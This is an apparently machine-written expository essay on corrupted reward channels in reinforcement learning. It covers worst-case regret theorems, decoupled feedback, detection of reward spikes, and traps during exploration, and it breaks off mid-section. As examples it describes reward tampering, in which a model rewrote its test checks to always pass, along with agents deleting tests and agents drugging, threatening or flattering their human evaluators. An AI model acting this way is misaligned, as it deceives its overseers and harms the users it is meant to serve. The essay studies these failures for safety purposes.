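# Corrupted reward channels, manipulated evaluators and the limits of exploration

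## What does it mean for a reward channel to be corrupted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error how to collect a high score, called its *reward*. It is used to train game players, robots and the language models behind chat assistants. A camera, some software and a person who judges the result may stand between what happens in the world and the reward the agent receives. Together these form the *reward channel*, and any of them can go wrong. *Reward corruption* occurs when such a fault gives the agent a high reward for something its designers would have scored low. Because the agent learns from the reward it receives, it will tend to do that thing again.

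### An assistant that learns from ratings

Suppose a software assistant answers its user's email. After each reply, the user rates it from one to five stars on her phone, and a program converts the rating into a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant is the agent. The user is the *evaluator*, the human or program whose judgement sets the reward. An *action* is anything the assistant can choose to do at a given step, such as sending a short reply or leaving a message for later, and the *state* is the situation in which it chooses. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

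The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The modeller decides how much of the world to include in the state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests the positions of dirt and obstacles for a robot vacuum cleaner, and the state of the whole physical universe for an agent that deals with the wider world. In the second case, the phone, the rating program and the user are all part of the state, and "the phone is broken" describes a state the assistant can be in.

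Rewards arrive over time, so the agent has to weigh early ones against late ones, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now counts for γ^*k* times its size. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As γ approaches 1, the agent plans further ahead, and a mistake with lasting effects reduces its total discounted reward by more.

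The assistant cannot know at the start which replies the user likes. Suppose its formal replies earn 0.6 and it has never tried an informal one. If it always does what currently looks best, it will keep writing formal replies forever. *Exploration* means taking an action to learn its effects rather than because it looks best. If the informal reply earns 0.2, the assistant loses 0.4 once. If it earns 0.9, the assistant gains 0.3 on every later reply, or 30 over a hundred replies, ignoring discounting. Exploring is worthwhile here as long as a failed trial changes nothing else.

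### True and observed reward

In the example so far, the number the assistant receives has stood for how well it did. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) instead distinguishes two rewards, adding to the MDP a function from true rewards to observed ones. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. The *true reward* is the number the state would earn if the channel worked as its designers intend. The two are equal when the user likes a reply and taps five stars, and the program passes on a 1. If her touchscreen cracks and registers every tap as five stars, a rude reply that she meant to give one star has a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1. A state in which the two rewards differ is called a *corrupt state*.

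Ordinary noise is a milder problem, and most reinforcement learning methods allow for it. The user's thumb sometimes slips up or down, but over many ratings the slips cancel out. The cracked screen's errors all go in the same direction, so more ratings only make the assistant more confident in the wrong number.

### Three places where the channel can fail

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) classifies an agent's interference with its own reward by its target: the inputs to the reward function, the function's source code, or the users whose feedback trains the function. The same categories apply to accidental failures.

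Everitt and colleagues illustrated a faulty sensor in 2017 with a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor is short-circuited by water in the shower. The robot observes the maximum reward for as long as it stands there. It can learn to stay without planning to or understanding its own wiring, because it only has to end up in the shower once while exploring and then repeat the behavior that produced the high reward.

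*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a real case of altered code corrupting a reward. The researchers were training a language model to continue text in ways that human raters would like. While tidying up their program, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing fluent sentences. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while the training ran and noticed only when it had finished. Because the bug corrupted the reward in nearly every state, an agent could not have escaped it by avoiding particular states.

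The model had no part in that bug, but in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) a model altered the code itself. The experimenters trained it on programming tasks and gave it write access to the test function that scored its work. During training, it learned to replace the function's checks with print statements that always passed. The experimenters had granted the access deliberately, to make this behaviour observable, and do not present the setup as typical of coding systems in use. An agent's interference with the process that produces its reward is called *reward tampering*. Corruption is a wider term that also covers the programmers' bug.

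Most examples of an altered evaluator are thought experiments. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a human who rewards an agent through a remote control with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. The remote works and the signal arrives intact, but the agent has invented a drug that makes people happy and ready to approve of anything, and it supplies the drug without limit. In a variant, the agent uses subtle cues to make the human falsely remember excellent work that has yet to be rewarded.

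### A bad reward function, faithfully computed

The best-known case of a reward producing unintended behavior involved no fault in any of these places. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

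The game counted every one of those targets correctly. The researchers had already made the mistake when they chose the score as a stand-in for winning. This is *misspecification*, in which the channel correctly delivers a reward function that does not express what its designers want. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), explain it with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that.

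Papers differ on whether a misspecified reward function counts as corruption, even when they share authors. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues counted the boat race as reward corruption, because in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the intended reward is low. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter listed the corruption of a reward function and its misspecification separately, and the 2019 paper on tampering sets aside the mere "gaming" of a reward function. One argument for the broad usage is that the agent can't tell from the number it receives which mistake lies behind it. But the narrow usage is more helpful to anyone who has to repair the system. An engineer can find a misspecified reward function by reading it and asking what behaviour would maximise it, but reading the rating program will never reveal that somebody has drugged the user. A better reward function also doesn't help much if the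 agent can overwrite it.

Programming tasks show that the line between the two is not sharp. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes environments in which an agent must repair a fault in a software project and earns its reward when a set of tests passes. Known ways of cheating include deleting tests, writing special cases for recognised test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Deleting a test alters the code that evaluates the agent. If the agent instead writes special cases for the inputs, the tests still run as written but are a poor measure of its work, much as the reward in the boat game was. Exiting early is harder to classify, because the tests are unchanged but the report of success no longer comes from them.

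*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object while a person judged its attempts from camera footage. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The camera, software and judge all worked as intended, yet the judge approved a grasp that had not happened. The failure can accurately be called either misspecification, because of the choice of viewpoint, or a corrupt state, because the picture that reached the judge was false.

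The same researchers say the distinction blurs because every task specification exists somewhere in the physical world, as a program on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and an agent acting in that world can sometimes influence it. For example, a system that directs traffic can please its users by giving good directions, but it can please them just as much by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

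### When the evaluator is a person

An engineer worried that the coding agent will edit the tests can take away its permission to do so. No permission setting can stop the email assistant from influencing its user, because its job is to write things that she and her correspondents will read, and that writing might mislead her or wear her down. She is part of the environment the assistant acts on, and its actions change her judgement.

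This also complicates the notion of true reward. *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defines it as the reward that a human supervisor assigns to a state. Taken literally, this definition fails when the supervisor is drugged, because she assigns a high reward to everything and everything then counts as truly good. (In the comments, tom4everitt accepts that one could model a human made irrational by drugs or propaganda in much the same way as a sensory error.) Defining true reward by what the designers intend avoids this problem, because they had her sober judgement in mind.

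Short-circuiting a sensor damages only equipment, whereas damage to the user's mind is bad in itself, whatever ratings follow from it. The agent can also corrupt the user's ratings without altering her mind. In another of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, the remote control responds only to its owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted link. The household robot threatens to break one of her vinyl records each time she gives less than the maximum reward. She understands what the robot is doing but gives it the maximum anyway.

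The rater may also be the person who would notice that something is wrong. After the accident with the flipped sign, the researchers wrote that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the assembly line, could have prevented it by letting any rater stop the training. That safeguard works when the fault is in the code and the raters' judgement is sound, but it fails along with the reward when the fault is in the rater. The loss is greater if the agent also relies on her for advice, because whatever impairs her judgement can then corrupt both the reward and the advice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that can let a human *advisor* choose an action, and *New paper* (2019), a notice about that work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats corruption of the advice channel alongside corruption of the reward channel.

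### Traps and regret

Some of this damage is temporary. Once the robot leaves the shower, its sensor dries out and the rewards are accurate again. A *trap*, by contrast, is a state that permanently lowers the value the agent can still achieve, where value means the discounted sum of future rewards. Kosoy gives a nearly minimal example in which an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 each round and leaves the agent where it is. The other moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does next. An agent that tries the second action to learn its effect can't use what it learns, because it can no longer get any reward.

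*Regret* is the value an agent loses compared with a policy that is optimal for the true environment. The assistant's failed informal reply added 0.4 to its regret, which then stopped growing. In Kosoy's example, if we ignore discounting, the regret grows by 1 every round forever.

When the reward channel may be corrupt, regret has to be measured in true reward. Suppose the assistant's best honest work gets 0.8 per reply in both true and observed reward. With an impaired user, it would observe 1 per reply while the true reward was 0. Moving from the honest work to the impaired user raises its observed reward by 0.2 per reply, but its regret grows by 0.8 per reply. The impaired state is corrupt, and it is also a trap if the user never recovers, but not if she recovers and puts things right. A trap can also exist without corruption. For example, an assistant that erases the only copy of the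 user's archive may receive low but honest ratings from then on.

Suppose an agent has never visited a certain state, and the reward channel may have failed there, perhaps because something has damaged the evaluator's brain in a way that makes her give high rewards. Should the agent ever enter that state to find out?

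## Can a learner tell from its rewards that they are corrupt?

Entering a suspect state makes sense only if the agent can learn there whether its reward is corrupt. Suppose the email assistant reaches the state in which its user is impaired, and the user gives it a reward of 1. A healthy user who loved the reply would also have given it a 1. Whether the assistant can tell the two cases apart depends on what else it knows, and in 2017 Everitt and colleagues worked out how much it would need to know.

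### The corrupt reward MDP

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP or CRMDP, is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each move between states, and a true reward function R with values between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns the true reward of each state into the observed one:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

In the robot's shower, for instance, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Because C depends on the state, the agent gets the same error every time it revisits a state. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, so only the reward can be false.

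The agent does not know T, R or C. It knows only a class of CRMDPs, which is the set of environments it might be in, and it chooses actions based on the history of states and observed rewards. The paper measures the agent's regret in true reward over *t* steps, without discounting. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all environments in the class.

### Two worlds with the same rewards

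Suppose the house robot chooses at each step between baking in the kitchen and standing in the shower, and always observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In one possible world, the channel is faithful, so the true rewards match the observed ones. In another, the channel inverts the rewards, so the kitchen is really worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, but it should stay in the shower in the first and in the kitchen in the second.

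Suppose the robot spends *k* of 100 steps in the shower. Its regret is 100 − *k* in the faithful world and *k* in the inverted world. Its observations are the same in both worlds, so *k* is too, and at least one of the two regrets must be 50 or more. The worst possible policy has a regret of 100. No policy has a worst case below half of that, and the robot can reach half by tossing a coin.

Everitt and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. They call this result a *no-free-lunch theorem*, after similar results about optimisation. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, which has true reward 1 − R(s) and a corruption function that undoes the reversal, C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). Both environments produce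 the same observed rewards, so the agent behaves identically in both, and its two true rewards at each step add up to 1.

Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least true reward that any policy can collect in the original environment over *t* steps, and let *G* be what the agent collects. The agent's regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror image, the best possible total is *t* − *m* and the agent collects *t* − *G*, so its regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the regret of the worst policy, so one of them must be at least half of that.

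The paper calls the result unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. Few designers would take seriously a world in which every reward is inverted, but nothing in the rewards could justify dismissing it. Designers dismiss it because they know how the sensor was built or what people are generally like, and the agent has to get that knowledge from a source other than its rewards.

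Collecting more data does not help either, because the shower, like the cracked phone screen, gives the same wrong reward every time. Methods that tolerate false rewards rely on the errors being intermittent. *Q-learning* is a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace some rewards with arbitrary numbers, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) lets the adversary falsify the agent's view of the next state as well. In both, chance determines at each step whether the feedback is genuine. As long as genuine feedback is more likely than false feedback, most visits to any one state produce genuine feedback, and a careful average can recover the truth.

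*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contains a similar calculation for language models that learn from pass-or-fail tests. If tests score every response and each verdict is flipped at random with probability *p*, the expected learning signal is multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, so it shrinks but keeps its direction while *p* is below one half. The paper cautions that this result depends on its particular way of flipping verdicts and does not hold for faulty checkers in general.

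An argument similar to the no-free-lunch one applies to the training of current language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic checker accepts or rejects a model's answers to mathematics or programming problems, and the model is rewarded for accepted answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and a hypothetical monitor that sees the complete training record, including every prompt, response and verdict and the model's parameters. The record would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were wrong, because an answer's correctness affects training only through the verdict. The monitor would therefore raise the alarm just as often when the checker had accepted no wrong answers as when it had accepted many. A monitor that could do the mathematics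 itself would escape this result, but only by adding information about correctness that the verdicts do not contain.

### When only a few states can be corrupt

Everitt and colleagues next asked what becomes possible if corruption is limited. They assumed that the designers can guarantee that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most *q* of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. They considered limiting the size of the error instead, but decided against it because in cases like the shower the observed reward can be 1 while the true reward is 0.

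Further assumptions make the agent's task even easier. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and it can stay in any state. Good states are also plentiful. For instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of one half or more.

Under these conditions they compared two agents that begin with a prior, a probability for each environment in the class, and update it as they learn. One agent maximises its expected observed reward. It does badly because it goes to the shower, where observed reward is high. The other, which they call the CR agent, uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward, and maximises its expected true reward. It avoids a highly rewarded state if it concludes that the reward there is probably corrupt. Even so, in the worst case it does just as badly as the first agent.

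To see why, suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them can be corrupt. After visiting them all, the CR agent will normally settle in one, say the state with observed reward 1. But in another environment in the class, that state has a true reward of only 1/6, and the state with observed reward 1/6 has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt, so this environment is within the limit, and it has as many good states as the first. The agent observes the same rewards, so it settles in the same state and collects 1/6 per step when it could have collected 1.

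A different prior might give the agent a different favourite, but the same construction would work against that one too. With *n* risky states, the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.99 when *n* is 100. The agent can't do better by staying in safe states, because in this construction they all have the lowest reward. The argument doesn't apply only if the agent's prior is so unusually evenly balanced that it has no favourite.

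This worst-case result does not establish how often the worst case occurs. An agent whose prior correctly treats such swaps as rare will seldom be harmed by one, but when it is, it never finds out, because nothing it observes afterwards conflicts with its mistake. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among the well-rewarded states, limits the loss when corrupt states are scarce but does not identify them.

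### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so its only evidence about a corrupt state with an inflated reward comes from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can learn about one state's reward while it is in another. A later training method called decoupled approval is based on the same idea.

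Suppose there are two states, rewards are either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can alter any report the agent receives in it. The table compares what the agent can conclude with and without cross-reports. Pairs in the last column give the true reward of state 1, then of state 2.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
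|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, which the agent knows to be false. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), so it still can't tell whether the promising state 2 is really worth anything.

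In general, an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other and can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states. A report received in a safe state is always true. Among more than 2*q* reports, at most *q* can be wrong, so the true ones form a majority, and they all agree. Under these conditions, the CR agent's average regret per step falls to zero. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. The agent in the table needed only two reports because they happened to agree, and would have needed a third if they had conflicted.

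The proof relies on an agent that moves at random until it has received every possible report in every state. That is harmless only because the theorem assumes there are no traps. But if the safe states supply reports on every state, the agent can stay in the laboratory and learn what a suspect state is worth without entering it.

Everitt and colleagues used the condition to compare four ways of teaching an agent what to value. Ordinary reinforcement learning does worst, because the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the condition holds only when nothing is corrupt. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, does somewhat better. The agent works alongside a human who knows the true reward, and it infers that reward from her actions. If she turns left, the places to the left are probably worth at least as much to her as those to the right. Her choices give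 the agent information about states a few steps away, but often from no more than 2*q* states.

The two safest methods are learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning. A story can describe any state, and an agent may hear stories in many places, so it is realistic to expect most reports to be honest. In the semi-supervised case, a supervisor occasionally carefully evaluates a situation, and she can do so while the agent is back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues suggest that combining several sources may be safer than relying on any one of them.

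### A cooperative agent that fools itself

Researchers disagreed about CIRL's middling position. Some argued that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its evidence, because its goal is to satisfy the human and it uses its observations only to learn what she wants. Others thought it was as vulnerable to corruption as any reinforcement learner. Everitt and colleagues responded with a two-state example of *wireheading*, in which an agent stays in a state because the signals there falsely indicate a high reward.

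In the example, the agent can go to state 1, go to state 2, or wait and let the human act. Waiting in state 1 reveals nothing about her preferences, because both of her actions have the same effect there. When the agent waits in state 2, it always sees her choose "stay", yet half the time they end up in state 1. She may prefer state 2 and have a "stay" action that works only half the time. She may instead prefer state 1 and be choosing "leave", which works half the time, while a faulty sensor shows the agent "stay". The agent can't distinguish these explanations however long it waits, because they predict the same observations. If it thinks sensor faults are unlikely, it will conclude that she prefers state 2 and remain there permanently. The agent's regret is then the maximum possible if the sensor is faulty.

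A commenter on tom4everitt's post about the example pointed out that the agent can enter state 2 from state 1 while the human cannot, and asked what would happen if both had the same options. The reply was that this difference is inessential. The example requires only that the agent can force a stay in state 2 and that the human's behaviour in state 1 carries no information about state 2. These conditions are more contrived than those in the example of a robot in a shower, and the 2017 paper accordingly allows that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones. But it rules out the stronger claim that treating human behaviour as evidence makes an agent immune.

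### When the reports are wrong together

Cross-checking works against errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those of a wet sensor. Everitt and colleagues note that an irrational human or a supervisor who misjudges things probably calls for different assumptions. For example, a sober supervisor can give the agent good evidence about a future in which it has drugged her. Once she is drugged, she may approve of that future and of everything else, wherever the agent is when it asks. All the states in which she is impaired are then corrupt, and they support one another. The post on CIRL similarly concedes that, although waiting for several sources of evidence may help somewhat, one can rebuild the example with a cluster of mutually consistent states in place of state 2.

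*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this limit as a theorem. The method scores each of a language model's responses twice, for instance once in the raw form used in training and once after converting it to ordinary text and back. A large gap between the scores suggests that the response has exploited a quirk of the scoring. The paper proves that this kind of inflation cannot be detected from a single score, and that a second score doesn't help if the corruption raises both by the same amount. The gap then doesn't change, so for any test based on it, the rates of false alarms and missed cases add up to at least one, which is no better than guessing.

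A similar problem arises in some training schemes where a language model answers a question many times and its most common answer is treated as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checkers, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and on 73 percent in the harder AIME 2024. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the reward the model was maximising continued to rise. The votes here are repeated answers from one model, not reports from the states of a CRMDP, but the majority rule still depends on a limit to the number of wrong reports, and nothing enforces that limit when a model trains on its own errors.

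### Checking a few rewards directly

Another solution is to check some of the rewards using information from outside the channel. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong before them. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers for correctness and used the results to steer training away from the errors. This raised correctness to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter.

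These results are encouraging about how much auditing is needed, but the test was easy. The auditor never erred, and the experimenters had built in only one way of cheating, copying the hint, so a sample of cases could represent the rest. Where errors are more varied, the choice of what to audit may matter more. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of majority voting in which obtaining true labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

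The agent also has to draw the right conclusion from the check. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, had language models play a game in which only one of two buttons earns a point. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press, accurately for the first four rounds. Then the reports may reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result. As in the kitchen and the shower, the models cannot tell from the reports alone which has happened. Nik Khah added one verified record, which gives the real result of a single round. A scorekeeper who starts lying in this game lies in every later round, so that record is enough to tell the two cases apart.

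The models nearly always recognized when a scorekeeper was lying, but they often accused an honest one of lying. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 percent when the buttons had swapped. The Qwen models' judgments of an honest scorekeeper also depended on whether the record concerned round five or round six, which is irrelevant to the answer.

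The 58 percent figure is the weaker of the two. On those prompts the model made mistakes even when the prompt included the answer, often enough to miss a standard that Nik Khah had set in advance. The models also date from 2024 and had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Newer systems that reason before answering might well do better. Even when the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they still followed the liar's report about a new pair of buttons more than 80 percent of the time.

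### Looking for spikes

All of these remedies use extra reports. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether an agent could manage with only its ordinary rewards if it knew something about how they vary between states. They assumed that the distance between states is known, and that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than this distance. Two states *clash* if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. Corruption is *spiky* if every corrupt state clashes with the honest states more than any honest state clashes with all the others. One can measure how much a state clashes by counting its clashes or by adding up their sizes.

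The detection method ranks all states by how much they clash with other states and works down from the highest. It marks a state as corrupt if that state clashes with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state that does not. If the assumptions hold, the method marks every corrupt state and no others.

One of their test environments is a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 in the top left corner. True rewards fall to 6 along the two far edges. Two other corners each have an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. The cells one step from the top right corner have rewards of 7 and 6, so the corner clashes with both, as well as with several cells farther away. An uncorrupted cell can clash only with the two corrupt corners, so the method marks the corners first, which leaves no clashes. It then replaces each corner's reward with the lowest value consistent with the uncorrupted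 cells, which is 6, the true reward.

A standard learning algorithm trained on the observed rewards went straight to a corrupt corner and collected an average true reward of 48. With the detection method added, it reached 64, the same as an algorithm that could see the true rewards. It needed 57,000 episodes, compared with about 31,000 for that algorithm. In a second grid, the best route crossed corrupt cells, a case the researchers' guarantee of an optimal policy does not cover. The method again reached 64, in about twice as many episodes.

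The researchers designed these small grids to be spiky and supplied the distance measure by hand. They name learning the distance from data as the priority for future work. In programming tasks, it is hard to see what the measure should be, since a correct one-character repair can take a program from failing every test to passing them all. The reward for that repair would look like a spike, and so would the reward for overwriting the tests. The method also needs a state's observed reward to judge that state, so the agent must first enter it and may do damage by entering.

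Looking for spikes in observed reward can miss the manipulation of a human, even if her ratings jump to the maximum overnight while the quality of the work stays the same. The method requires true rewards to vary smoothly too, and scrambling someone's brain is so harmful that it sharply lowers the true reward. Suppose the true and observed rewards are both 0.8 in an honest state, while in a neighbouring state the user is impaired, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1. Since the true rewards differ by 0.8, the distance between the two states must be at least 0.8. The observed rewards differ by only 0.2, so the method does not flag them. The more harmful the manipulation, the further apart the two states must be, and the larger the jump in ratings that the method allows.

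The learner could still detect the impaired state if its reward were inconsistent with honest, low rewards in nearby states. But the user in a nearby state is likely to be nearly as impaired, with ratings that are wrong in the same direction. Gradual manipulation is even harder to detect. If an assistant flatters its user a little more each day, her ratings may never rise faster than the distance measure allows.

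## Why do standard learning algorithms enter such states?

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms enter corrupt states because they learn what an unfamiliar action does by trying it. If observed rewards cannot show that a state is corrupt, the obvious precaution is to avoid suspect states, but these algorithms do not do so. The proofs that they learn well usually assume that a bad trial never does permanent damage, which is false if the trial leaves the email assistant's user impaired for life.

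### When a mistake is permanent

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly with time. However well the agent behaves from then on, it keeps losing at least a fixed amount per step on average. After an ordinary mistake, the total loss levels off.

The same difference appears in discounted reward if the agent plans far enough ahead. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and then lets γ approach 1. If one bad reply lowers the assistant's reward by 0.4, the loss on this scale is 0.04 when γ is 0.9, 0.0004 when γ is 0.999, and zero in the limit. If the user is instead permanently impaired, so that every reply earns a true reward of 0 rather than 0.8, the loss is 0.8 for any γ. An action avoids traps, in Kosoy's sense, if no other action in the same state has a higher value in the limit.

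### Two worlds with one action swapped

Kosoy's two-action example has a safe action, *a*, and a fatal one, *b*. Kosoy pairs this environment with a second one that is identical except that *a* is fatal and *b* is safe.

Suppose an agent does not know which environment it is in and chooses *a* first with probability *p*. It falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − *p* in the original environment and *p* in the swapped one. One of these probabilities must be at least one half, so without further information, any algorithm has an expected regret of at least about *T*/2 over *T* steps in one of the two environments.

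This resembles the choice between the kitchen and the shower, but there the robot could watch forever without learning which world it was in. Here the rewards are uncorrupted and a single step reveals which world the agent is in, but in the bad case the agent can no longer use what it has learned. Adding a harmless third action that always gives a reward of 0.5 would not help. An agent that kept choosing it would avoid the trap but lose 0.5 per step compared with the best policy, so its regret would still grow linearly.

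*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that avoids an untried action might miss the high reward, but trying it might leave the agent with low reward forever. An agent whose prior makes it 99 percent sure that *a* is safe should choose *a*, but in the swapped environment it still falls into the trap on its first step.

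### Assuming that no traps exist

Most of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from anything. A common version of this assumption is *ergodicity*, which here means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Everitt and colleagues made this kind of assumption when they proved that decoupled feedback lets an agent learn the true rewards.

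In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent's regret grows more slowly than linearly if the environment is recoverable, and describes the recoverability assumption as unavoidable for this result.

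*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that, without recoverability, even a policy that is optimal for the true environment can enter a trap, because it maximises discounted reward. Suppose γ is 0.5, and the assistant can either earn 0.4 per step forever or earn 1 now and nothing afterwards. The discounted totals are 0.8 and 1, so it chooses the second option. In undiscounted reward, it then falls 0.4 further behind the first option at every later step. The assistant isn't exploring when it makes this choice, and it knows exactly what will happen.

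Simplifying assumptions are often harmless when they are only roughly true. For example, algorithms that assume noise follows a bell curve often do only slightly worse on real noise. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that ergodicity is an exception, because an algorithm that assumes it can recover from every mistake has no reason to avoid irreversible ones.

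### Starting again after each episode

The other usual workaround is to divide learning into *episodes*. A game-playing program that loses starts the next game from the same opening position, so no mistake affects more than one game. In another version, nothing resets, but researchers change the definition of regret. In each episode, they compare the agent with a policy that acted exactly as the agent did in all earlier episodes and acts optimally from then on. An agent already in a trap therefore has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues note that by this standard an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success.

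A real reset restores only what the designers know how to restore. They can reload the assistant's software, empty its outbox and return a simulated robot to its starting position. But if the assistant has damaged its user's judgement, she begins the next episode with that damage, even though the designers model her as back in the initial state. Her inflated ratings may then make the assistant seem to be doing better than it did in earlier episodes.

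If someone noticed the fault, the designers could repair the reward channel by replacing her with another rater, but that would not undo the harm to her. They could also train the assistant with a simulated user, which they can reset completely. Kosoy objects that relying on simulation may leave out intricacies of the physical world. A simulated user would have to reproduce the ways a real person's judgement can fail, including ways nobody has discovered yet.

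### Random exploration

Many algorithms explore by occasionally choosing an action at random. Suppose an agent does this 10 percent of the time in a state with two actions, one of them fatal. On each visit, it takes the fatal action with a probability of at least 5 percent, so its chance of surviving 100 visits is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to achieve sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

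Exploring less and less often may not keep an agent safe. If the agent chooses at random with probability 1/*t* on its *t*-th visit, its chance of surviving is about 5.6 percent over 100 visits and 0.6 percent over 10,000. If the probability falls faster, as 1/*t*², the agent has about a 36 percent chance of never taking the fatal action by accident. But it also has the same chance of never discovering a harmless action better than any it knows.

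Thompson sampling explores more selectively, but it can still try a disastrous plan. Suppose a plan would impair the user, but the assistant assigns a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that this plan is best, and only trying it could change that probability. The assistant will adopt the plan in about one draw out of twenty, so the probability that it tries the plan within 50 draws is about 92 percent.

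### Optimal in the long run

Since no algorithm can guarantee low regret when there may be traps, researchers have looked for a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines an agent as *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, whichever of them it is in, it behaves optimally in the limit. Write *h* for everything that has happened to the agent up to time *t*, V*(*h*) for the highest value it could still achieve from there, and V^π(*h*) for the value its policy π will achieve. The condition is that

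V*(*h*) − V^π(*h*) → 0 as *t* → ∞

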